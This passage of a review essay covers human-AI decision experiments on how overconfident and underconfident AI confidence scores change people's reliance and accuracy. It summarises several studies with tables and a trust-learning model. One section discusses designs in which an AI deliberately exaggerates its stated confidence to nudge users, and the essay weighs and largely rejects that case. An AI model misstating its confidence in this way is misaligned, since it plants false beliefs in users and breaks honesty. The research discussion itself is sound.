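If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, then out of 100 such questions, only the person is right on about 29 and only the AI is right on about 19. A person who always follows the AI gives up those 29 correct answers and gains the 19, so their accuracy falls from 65% to 55%.

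Now suppose the AI displays 60% confidence but is right 75% of the time. The person, who is right 65% of the time, sees the lower number and keeps their own answer. Per 100 cases, switching to the AI's answer would have corrected about 26 mistakes and introduced about 16, so keeping their own answer lowers the person's accuracy by ten percentage points.

| | Person's accuracy | AI's stated confidence | AI's accuracy | What the person does | Result | Best available |
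| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident AI | 65% | 75% | 55% | Follows the AI | 55% | 65% |
| Underconfident AI | 65% | 60% | 75% | Keeps own answer | 65% | 75% |

Each error lowers the score by ten points compared with the better choice. But only overconfidence leaves the person with a lower score than they would have had alone, because someone who ignores good advice still has their own answer.

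Miscalibration leads to a wrong choice only when the person's own chance of being right lies between the AI's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If the overconfident AI were right 70% of the time, the person should still switch, even though 75% overstates its accuracy. When an AI displays 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow it anyway, and someone who is right 95% of the time won't follow it. Someone who is right 80% of the time will be misled into following it when their own answer is more likely to be right.

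### Do people compare their confidence with the AI's?

People seem to weigh an AI's confidence against their own, at least roughly, when deciding whether to follow it. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), 75 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as cats, boats and clocks. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw an image classifier's suggestions, with darker shading for higher confidence. When the classifier disagreed with them, people switched to its answer most often if their own confidence was low and the classifier's was high. They also switched more often when the classifier was more accurate overall, so they weren't relying on the displayed confidence alone.

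People can be good at judging when to rely on an AI's advice. In a companion experiment, 60 other people saw the advice alongside the picture, and Tejeda and colleagues used a statistical model to infer when it had changed their minds. Their average strategy for using the advice ranked between the 87th and 97th percentile of all possible strategies, depending on the classifier. However, these people learned the right answer after every picture, and most people are already very good at recognising familiar things such as cats.

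People's own confidence also affects how often they adopt an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials, from only 27 people, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. People with the lowest self-confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest.

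People also favour themselves when comparing their own judgement with an AI's. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. After seeing an artificial adviser's estimate, they could move their estimate some or all of the way towards it. Each person worked with seven advisers. On average, one was 20 points more confident than the participant and another was 20 points less confident, though both were as accurate as the participant.

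People adjusted to the different advisers but gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, even when the researchers told them how each adviser behaved and how they had behaved themselves. This bias should make disuse more common and misuse less common. For example, someone who is right 65% of the time but is 75% confident in their answer will reject a well-calibrated AI that displays 70% confidence.

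People's confidence in themselves is also partly linked to the AI's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own final decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied more on a chatbot's advice were afterwards more confident in both the AI and themselves. They had also failed to check its output thoroughly and missed key information. So a confident mistake by the AI may leave a person with the wrong answer and less inclined to doubt it.

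### City photographs

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested overconfidence and underconfidence in the same experiment. They showed 126 people photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and asked which city each one came from. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. They practiced on 10 photographs before doing the 30 that counted, and never learned which answers were right.

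The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for everyone. Its confidence averaged 60% for 42 of the participants, 70% for another 42 and 80% for the rest, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average. The researchers therefore varied the overall level of confidence, whereas the teleoperation experiment varied metacognitive sensitivity. (They call the 70% version well calibrated, though strictly they matched only its average confidence to its accuracy.)

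| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption of the AI's answer | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Misuse | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy over first answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

An overconfident AI led people to follow its wrong advice more often (misuse) but barely changed how often they rejected its correct advice (disuse). An underconfident AI increased disuse but barely changed misuse. Each roughly halved the gain from having an AI. Most participants thought the AI's confidence scores were about right.

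Li and colleagues define disuse as not switching to a correct recommendation. Their disuse figures, which are high even for the calibrated AI (73%), apparently include people who had already chosen the correct answer and had nothing to switch. People can't have rejected 73% of the corrections they needed. They were right on 65.1% of these photographs without help, so on about 24 in every 100 the person would have been wrong and the AI right. If people had accepted only 27% of those corrections, their accuracy would have risen by less than 7 points, but it rose by 11.9.

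On that reading, and assuming people changed their answers only to match the AI's, the percentages can be converted to counts per 100 photographs. People with the calibrated AI corrected about 19 mistakes and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. People with the overconfident AI also corrected about 19 mistakes but changed between 11 and 12 right answers to wrong ones. People with the underconfident AI corrected only about 12 mistakes and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones. They avoided a little bad advice but missed far more good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for people with the calibrated AI.

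Overconfidence did not lead people to accept more corrections, although a higher confidence score should make right advice more persuasive too. Perhaps there was little room for improvement, since people with the calibrated AI already accepted about three-quarters of the corrections they needed.

The adoption figures are roughly consistent with the idea that people compare their own confidence with the AI's. The figures appear to be shares of the photographs on which person and AI disagreed. If the AI's scores were evenly spread and everybody followed any score above 65%, people would have switched to the AI's answer in a third of disagreements with the underconfident AI, two-thirds with the calibrated AI and all of them with the overconfident AI. The actual figures rise in the same order but less steeply, which makes sense if people were surer about some photographs than others. Li and colleagues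 asked participants about their self-confidence in general, not about each answer, so they didn't observe the comparison directly.

They also ran a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into parts that run through other measured variables and a part left over. Compared with the calibrated AI, the overconfident AI reduced the gain by 4.7 points:

−6.2 (through misuse) + 2.9 (through adoption) − 1.3 (left over) = −4.7, with rounding

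For the underconfident AI, the total was −5.4 points: −9.1 through disuse, +3.2 through adoption and +0.5 left over. The leftover part was not statistically distinguishable from zero for either AI, and Li and colleagues conclude that misuse and disuse fully account for the damage.

The mediation analysis is less informative than it sounds, because a person's gain in accuracy is, almost by definition, the number of mistakes they corrected minus the number of right answers they spoiled. Misuse (following wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting right advice) measure nearly the same things, so they were almost bound to explain the gain. The positive terms for adoption are consistent with this. If misuse stays fixed, extra adoption means following more right advice, which helps. If disuse stays fixed, extra adoption means following more wrong advice, so the positive term for the underconfident AI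 reflects people following less of it. The random assignment already shows that the confidence scores changed people's behaviour, and the mediation analysis adds a breakdown of the resulting change in accuracy.

All three groups improved on their first answers, but the gain was roughly 5 points smaller with the miscalibrated AIs than with the calibrated one. Even the teams with miscalibrated AIs may have done at least as well as the AI alone. Adding each gain to the 65.1% baseline gives about 72% with the underconfident or overconfident AI and 77% with the calibrated one, compared with 70% for the AI alone. However, the baseline is an average for the whole set of photographs, not each group's own starting score, so a two-point margin over the AI is too small to rely on.

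### Logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a much larger difference in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI, labeled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that 10 of the 20 (50%) were right. Participants in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

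Fregosi and colleagues call a recommendation calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven puzzles). The other five puzzles had medium-confidence recommendations. Between first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

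They also report two ratios from an earlier paper, *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Automation bias is measured among people who had the right answer and then got wrong advice. It is the odds that they ended up wrong divided by the odds that they stayed right. Conservatism bias is measured among people who had a wrong answer and then got right advice. It is the odds that they stayed wrong divided by the odds that they ended up right. Either ratio is below 1 when people made the better choice more often than the worse one.

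| | Calibrated puzzles | Miscalibrated puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in accuracy | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

These are ratios of odds, not of rates, but they imply approximate rates. People gave up a right answer about one time in eight when the wrong advice was labelled low-confidence, and about one time in three when it was labelled high-confidence. People who had a wrong answer accepted right advice about 60% of the time when it was labelled high-confidence and less than 20% of the time when it was labelled low-confidence. Disuse was therefore the bigger problem here, because people rejected right advice with a low-confidence label more often than they accepted wrong advice with a high-confidence label.

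The gap of 18 points is hard to interpret because calibration here depends on whether the advice was correct. If the calibrated puzzles had contained more correct advice, people would have gained more on them whatever the labels were. Fregosi and colleagues don't report how much of the advice in each set was correct, but this can be estimated from their odds ratios. An odds ratio changes slightly with the number of puzzles in the calculation, and the paper gives the ratios for two different groupings of the same puzzles. The figures fit best with four correct recommendations out of eight on the calibrated puzzles and four out of seven on the miscalibrated ones. The miscalibrated set would then have had slightly better advice, so the quality of the advice doesn't explain the gap.

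Everyone in the experiment used the same AI, and its confidence labels barely separated its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. It was right on four of its seven high-confidence recommendations and four of its eight low-confidence ones. Across all 20 puzzles, its AUROC2 comes to about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Nobody worked with a calibrated AI, because the "calibrated" puzzles are only those on which an almost random label happened to match whether the recommendation was correct.

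The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, and that the labels change how they respond to both correct and incorrect advice. It doesn't show that fixing an AI's calibration would produce an 18-point gain. People who worked with a reliable AI for longer might trust its labels more than these participants did, and people who kept working with an unreliable one might learn to ignore its labels.

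The puzzles may also have differed. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so any difference between puzzles would look like an effect of their labels. Fregosi and colleagues chose puzzles of similar difficulty but acknowledge that this may not be enough, and one result suggests it wasn't. If people defer more to more confident advice, wrong advice labeled medium confidence should lead people to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong advice labeled low confidence. It led them to change fewer, with an automation bias of 0.07 against 0.14. Each of these figures is based on only three or four puzzles, and having 184 participants doesn't make up for that.

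As in the photograph experiment, people on average did no worse than they would have alone, even on the miscalibrated puzzles. But they did much worse on those puzzles than the AI. If they started near the pilot study's 26%, they finished at about 28%, when following every recommendation would have given them 57%. On the calibrated puzzles they would have finished at about 46%, close to the AI's 50%. Although no one had told them so, people this far behind the AI would have done best by ignoring the labels and always following its advice.

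### Would people do better without the score?

Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answers without any confidence score. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) made that comparison in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, with 135 people and the same kind of distorted pictures. Half the participants saw the classifier's confidence and half saw only its top answer. The researchers used three classifiers, one well below human accuracy, one about equal to it and one above it.

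Showing people the weakest classifier's confidence lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23% and raised the odds of them changing their first answer by 56%. Showing the best classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% and lowered the odds of a change by 30%. With the middle classifier, showing confidence led people to change their answers more often but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

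The weakest classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that its scores misled people. If so, a badly calibrated score would be worse than none. But the classifiers differed in both accuracy and calibration, as the researchers point out, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. People who saw confidence scores also saw every answer the classifier considered likely, while the others saw only one. With a weak classifier, some of the extra changes may have come from people picking its second or third guess.

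Even so, people with the weakest classifier were more accurate after seeing its advice than before, with or without confidence scores. The improvement was smaller when they saw the scores.

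## Can miscalibrated confidence be harmless or even useful?

Overconfidence can improve people's decisions if the AI is much better at the task than they are and they would otherwise ignore too much of its advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou showed this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) by exaggerating an AI's confidence. Other experiments found that better confidence scores made little difference, but most of them did not test the harm described so far.

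### An AI that exaggerates

Participants answered 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Depending on the task, they judged the period of a painting, the city in a picture, whether an online comment was sarcastic or how much a person earned. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale with "unsure" in the middle and certainty at either end. A marker then showed the AI's answer on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again. They never learned which answers were right. (The "AI" was really the average answer of people who had done the task earlier.)

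Vodrahalli and colleagues first used data from 246 people to build a model of how people use advice. One part predicts whether a person will move the pointer at all, which happened about half the time. The other predicts how far they will move it. The researchers then searched for the change to the AI's confidence that would most improve the simulated people's final answers. They considered changes of the form

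logit(shown confidence) = α × logit(AI's confidence) + β

where confidence refers to the answer the AI recommends, so it is never below 50%. Raising β lifts the lowest confidence that the AI can show, which is 73% when β is 1. Raising α makes the shown confidence climb faster as the AI becomes surer. The recommendation itself never changes. The ranking of the scores doesn't change either, so AUROC2 stays the same. The best-fitting version had a large β, which made the AI look fairly confident even when it was close to guessing.

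The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and showed about half of them the exaggerated confidence. Final accuracy rose in nearly all the tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in the United Kingdom, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The overall gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but with about 25 people per version of each task, the figures for individual tasks are imprecise.

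The exaggeration helped people use the AI but did not produce complementarity. The clearest example is a follow-up on the painting task, where the AI alone was right 90.1% of the time.

| Confidence shown | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Exaggerated | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always halfway between unsure and certain | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% |
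| Always nearly certain | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% |

Even the best group finished more than seven points below the AI. The groups in the last two rows saw the same confidence on every painting, so they couldn't use it to tell when the AI was likely to be wrong, yet they finished at least as high as the group that saw the original scores. The groups are too small and started too far apart for a reliable ranking of the four displays. Still, the results suggest that exaggeration worked mainly by getting people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, and much less by helping them judge when to trust it.

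### How two errors can cancel out

According to Stanford HAI, people changed their answers far more often when the AI was 80% or 90% confident than when it was 60% or 70% confident. They tended to ignore the less confident advice even when it was better than their own judgement. Exaggerating the AI's confidence can offset this tendency.

Suppose a person knows they are right 65% of the time on some kind of question, but follows the AI only if its confidence is at least ten points above their own. They won't follow a calibrated AI that reports 70%, although they would do better if they did. If α is 1 and β is 0.54, the AI reports 80% instead, and they follow it. They now follow the AI whenever its real chance of being right is above about 64%, which is almost exactly the ideal threshold of 65%.

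Another person might also be right 65% of the time but have no such bias, and follow the AI whenever it shows more than 65%. With the same exaggeration, they would follow it whenever its real chance of being right is above 52%, including on questions where their own answer is more likely to be right. An exaggeration that corrects one person's bias can therefore mislead someone who doesn't share it. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a single adjustment for everyone.

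The bias is well supported. Zonca and colleagues found it when people judged moving dots. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports it in an online fact-checking experiment, where people responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they doubted the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight and did no better on average with them than without them. But the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. If both rest on the same scan, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, and a more confident AI would make this mistake worse.

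The participants in the exaggeration experiment may have had another reason to hold back from following the AI. The researchers told them it was about 80% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the paintings and 87.5% of the city pictures. Its original confidence scores were probably also too low on these two tasks, where the gains were largest. The AI's average position on the scale, counting wrong answers as negative, was similar in every task, although its accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%. Vodrahalli and colleagues call the AI roughly calibrated because its ECE was 0.074, but they calculated this over all four tasks together. Some of the exaggeration may therefore have corrected scores that were too low.

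### Why overconfidence helped here and hurt elsewhere

This result conflicts most directly with Li and colleagues' city-photograph experiment, in which an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one did. Both experiments raised the AI's overall confidence and measured people's final accuracy, and one of Vodrahalli's tasks also used pictures of cities.

The most likely explanation is the difference in how much more accurate the AI was than unaided people. Its lead on Vodrahalli's tasks was 26 points for paintings and 17 for cities, compared with about 5 points in the photograph experiment. People judging paintings with the AI's advice were about 79% accurate, and always following it would have raised that to 90%. In the photograph experiment, people with the calibrated AI were apparently already more accurate than the AI alone, so getting them to follow it more could easily make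 them less accurate.

Vodrahalli's simulations are consistent with this explanation. The predicted benefit of exaggeration was 3.1 points when the AI was 85% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and only 0.7 points at 75%. But neither experiment directly varied the AI's lead with real participants, so the explanation remains untested.

Vodrahalli's results conflict less with the robot experiment, because Nguyen and colleagues made the AI's confidence less informative, whereas Vodrahalli's main adjustment kept the AI's answers, right and wrong, in the same order of confidence. The displays with constant confidence did remove that information, but people judging paintings could do without it because the AI was so much better at the task than they were.

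### When better scores change little

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people can use confidence scores sensibly and still gain nothing. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions, each time choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, expressed as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people.

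Showing people the AI's confidence led them to rely on the AI more when that confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less when it was below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration. The accuracy of the final predictions did not improve significantly.

They explain this by saying that the same cases were hard for people and the AI. On average, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Falling back on their own answer therefore didn't help when the AI's confidence was low, and they mostly agreed with it already when its confidence was high. Some participants also saw the person's marital status, which their version of the AI lacked, but this made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI. The extra information can't have been much of an advantage, since leaving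 it out lowered the AI's accuracy by only one percentage point.

This AI was well calibrated, and nobody worked with a miscalibrated one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that miscalibration is harmless. It shows that even good confidence scores are of little use to people who have nothing to add. (With only nine people in each of its eight conditions, it could also have missed a modest improvement.)

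*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared raw confidence with calibrated confidence. Fifty people without medical training judged whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer. Some saw no confidence score, while others saw a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or the calibrated score as a frequency. Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, which was right on 80% of the images.

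The results of this study are less favourable than Nalisnick and colleagues suggest when they describe it as finding that confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. People who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was more confident (p < 0.001), but people who saw either kind of percentage were not. None of the displays significantly reduced how often people switched to a wrong recommendation, which happened in 44% to 61% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it.

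The comparison was also a weak test of calibration. The raw scores averaged 88% and the calibrated ones 80%, both far above the 53% that people managed alone, so the difference should rarely change what people do. The benefit of frequencies is also hard to attribute to calibration, because no group saw raw scores in that format. The format also changed the numbers. Instead of "72", people read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. The second number is roughly the confidence squared, so it falls faster than the confidence does, from 81 at 90% confidence to 36 at 60%. People may have responded to this wider spread rather than to the use of frequencies.

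*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) is the closest later work to Vodrahalli's. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and asked another 175 people whether to approve loans. Calibrating the AI reduced its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's decisions followed its predictions about as closely as they did without calibration.

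The researchers then adjusted the calibrated scores using prospect theory, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. The adjustment compensates by making the scores more extreme. With the study's settings, 80% appears as about 94% and 20% as about 13%. People's decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely in both tasks, although they didn't say they trusted the AI more.

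The result from Nizri and colleagues supports the idea that exaggeration offsets underweighting, but it doesn't replicate the gain in accuracy. They measured the correlation between predictions and decisions, not whether the decisions were better. Correlation is also a poor test of calibration because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the predictions. If every prediction were ten points too high, people could make worse decisions while the correlation stayed the same.

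### Would exaggeration keep working?

Vodrahalli's participants answered 32 questions without feedback, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. *Learning to Trust* found that people who get feedback can learn to correct for an overconfident AI. If they do, the exaggeration stops working, and the AI might have to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence of the AI they work with. An AI that exaggerates its confidence may therefore also make people surer of their own answers, and so harder to persuade. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is reasonable if the AI is nearly always right, but not if its confidence is inflated.

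If the aim is to improve people's own judgement, an underconfident AI may be more useful than a well-calibrated one. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about five points. Its members' estimates became less extreme in general, but they didn't get noticeably better than the other groups at telling which cells were hard. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group.

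This concerns what people can do once they no longer have the AI, so it doesn't contradict Vodrahalli's result. But it means that the same display could help people make decisions while they have the AI and still be the wrong one to learn from.

### Should an AI misstate its confidence?

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use. They also defend the altered number as a nudge. If people hear "70%" as less than 70%, showing them 80% may give them a more accurate idea of how good the advice is.

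This defence works only for people who misread the number in that way. Anyone who takes it literally ends up with a false belief, and people often need a probability for more than choosing the more likely answer. A doctor deciding whether a small chance of cancer justifies a biopsy needs to know how small it is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* sensibly proposes keeping the calibrated probability available in teaching and being open about any altered version and its purpose. The same approach would suit decision support.

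Exaggerating an AI's confidence helps most when the AI is much more accurate than people, but the case for it is also weakest then, because the AI could decide alone. If an AI is right on 90% of paintings and people on 64%, letting the AI decide would be more accurate than misleading people into following it more often. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for fact-checking. The best policy in their experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who saw the AI's full prediction.

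When a person has to decide, developers can adapt the AI's confidence to its users without exaggerating it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card-guessing game. They adjusted the AI's confidence to better match the real odds, separately for people who were sure of their own judgment and people who were unsure. Participants then made the best guess about two percentage points more often, which is a small gain.

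## Can people notice miscalibration and correct for it?

People seldom notice on their own that an AI's confidence is too high or too low. If they learn after every case whether the AI was right, they can correct for a consistent bias in its scores, at least when those scores are informative. Telling people that the AI is miscalibrated has worked less well, because it also made them doubt correct answers.

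### Noticing without help

After the 10 practice photographs, Li and colleagues asked the people in their city-photograph experiment whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI picked the right option, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI's confidence scores, its answers or its overall ability.

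Without feedback, though, participants could only judge the AI by comparing its answers with their own. Suppose someone is right on 65% of the photographs and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. They would agree with an AI that is right 70% of the time on about 51 photographs in 100, and with one that is right 80% of the time on 55 or 56. Nobody could detect that difference in 10 photographs. Feedback on those 10 wouldn't have shown whether the AI was well calibrated either, because even a perfectly calibrated AI that reports 80% confidence gets three or more of them wrong about a third of the time.

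The low detection rates are therefore weak evidence about how perceptive people are. They do show that when people can't check the scores, they assume the scores are about right.

### Telling people that the AI is miscalibrated

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people the information the first group had lacked. Before practising, participants read a statement that said whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident and explained the term. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. As in the first experiment, they received no feedback on the 30 photographs that counted.

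In the experiment with disclosure and feedback, 76.2% of participants recognised the underconfident AI and 73.8% the overconfident one. Since they had just read the answer, these figures mainly measure whether they remembered and believed it. The table shows what they did with the knowledge. The first figure in each cell comes from the first experiment and the second from this one.

| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
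| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.2 → 5.0 | 5.2 → 4.4 |
| Adoption | 40.5% → 44.9% | 57.0% → 58.8% | 69.6% → 46.1% |
| Misuse | 29.6% → 32.1% | 28.2% → 29.1% | 41.3% → 31.6% |
| Disuse | 83.3% → 80.3% | 73.0% → 72.7% | 73.2% → 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 → 7.0 | 11.9 → 12.5 | 7.2 → 8.0 |

People who knew that their AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. Per 100 photographs, calculated as before, they changed about 6 right answers to wrong ones instead of 11 or 12, but corrected only about 14 mistakes instead of 19. The two effects nearly cancelled out. People who knew that their AI was underconfident trusted it less, but their behaviour did not change significantly.

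The two groups with miscalibrated AIs behaved almost identically, although one had read that the AI's confidence scores were too high and the other that they were too low. If people had adjusted the scores accordingly, the second group would have followed the AI more often than the first. Both groups seem to have taken what they read as a general reason to doubt the AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

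The wording of the statements may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, the researchers gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a score of 80% would get 60%, below the 65% that people averaged alone, and would sensibly keep their own answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the example of underconfidence was equally exaggerated and should have made people follow that AI much more. Still, the experiment doesn't show that a more exact statement, such as "when this AI reports 80%, it is right 70% of the time", would fail.

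The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within them, because the researchers randomly assigned people to an AI but not to an experiment. With 42 people per group, the results are compatible with disclosure and feedback having increased the gain with either miscalibrated AI by up to about four points. That would be most of the gain that people lost to miscalibration, so the lack of a significant improvement doesn't show that disclosure and feedback didn't help.

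### Learning from feedback

*Learning to Trust* reports much more encouraging results. In this experiment, 200 people had to work out for themselves how an AI's confidence related to its accuracy. On each of 50 trials, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI thought was more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct, immediately learned the answer, and earned a cent if they were right. There were in fact equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only clue to whether it was correct.

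The AI was right on half the trials for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of its confidence.

| | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
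| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

At first, people using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. They ended up doing as well as people using the standard AI.

The reversed AI was harder to learn because high confidence meant that it was probably wrong. The researchers counted people as learners if they judged more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. With the reversed AI, 44% of people fell short, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, the judgements of those who fell short were almost unrelated to the AI's confidence, which suggests they had learned that the scores were misleading but not that they could use them in reverse.

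### How the learning works

The researchers explain these results with a model in which each person carries around two numbers. One is an intercept b, the person's general trust in the AI. The other is a slope w, how strongly they respond to its confidence. If the AI states confidence c, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Both sides are log-odds. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Someone with a lower b is more sceptical at every level of confidence, and someone with a higher w distinguishes more sharply between high and low confidence. Someone with a negative w trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

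After each trial, the person compares what they expected with what happened. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and the two numbers change in proportion to it:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The α's are learning rates, which set how much one surprise changes a person's expectations. They can differ between trials on which the AI was right and trials on which it was wrong. The model updates expectations with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe how animals learn to associate events.

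On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Suppose that such a person sees the overconfident AI report 60% confidence, which is 0.405 in log-odds. The right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.405 = 0.88, so they believe the AI is right with probability 0.71. It turns out to be wrong, and the prediction error is −0.71. For wrong answers from this AI, the average learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, which gives

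new b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.71 = 0.27

new w = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.71 × 0.405 = 0.68

Next time the AI reports 60%, the person will give it a 63% chance of being right instead of 71%. Nearly all of the change is in b, so their trust has also fallen at other confidence levels, for example from 89% to 85% when the AI reports 90%.

Suppose the AI then reports 90% and is right. The learning rates for right answers were 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w, so this time the slope moves more, from 0.68 to 0.85. The person's belief goes back up to 90% at the high score but only to 66% at the low one. After two trials, the difference between these beliefs has grown from 18 points to 24, and the person has started to discount the AI's middling scores while still trusting its high ones.

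By the end of the experiment, people with the overconfident AI had an average b of −1.9 and a w of roughly 2.8. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the confidence at which they thought the AI was as likely to be right as wrong. That confidence rose from about 30% at the start to about 66%, close to the best cut-off of roughly 75%.

The model matched people's judgements on 75% of trials, which is good for such a simple rule. The other quarter remains unexplained, and other learning rules might fit about as well.

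### After a run of confident mistakes

An AI's confidence may also become miscalibrated for a while and then recover. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 made-up questions, along with its confidence in each answer. The questions were designed so that nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was right.

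One group saw 60 ordinary cases, in which the AI was right about 70% of the time and usually more confident when it was right. A second group saw 10 ordinary cases, then 5 in which the AI was wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary cases. A third group saw the same sequence, except that in the middle 5 cases the AI was right with only 10% to 40% confidence.

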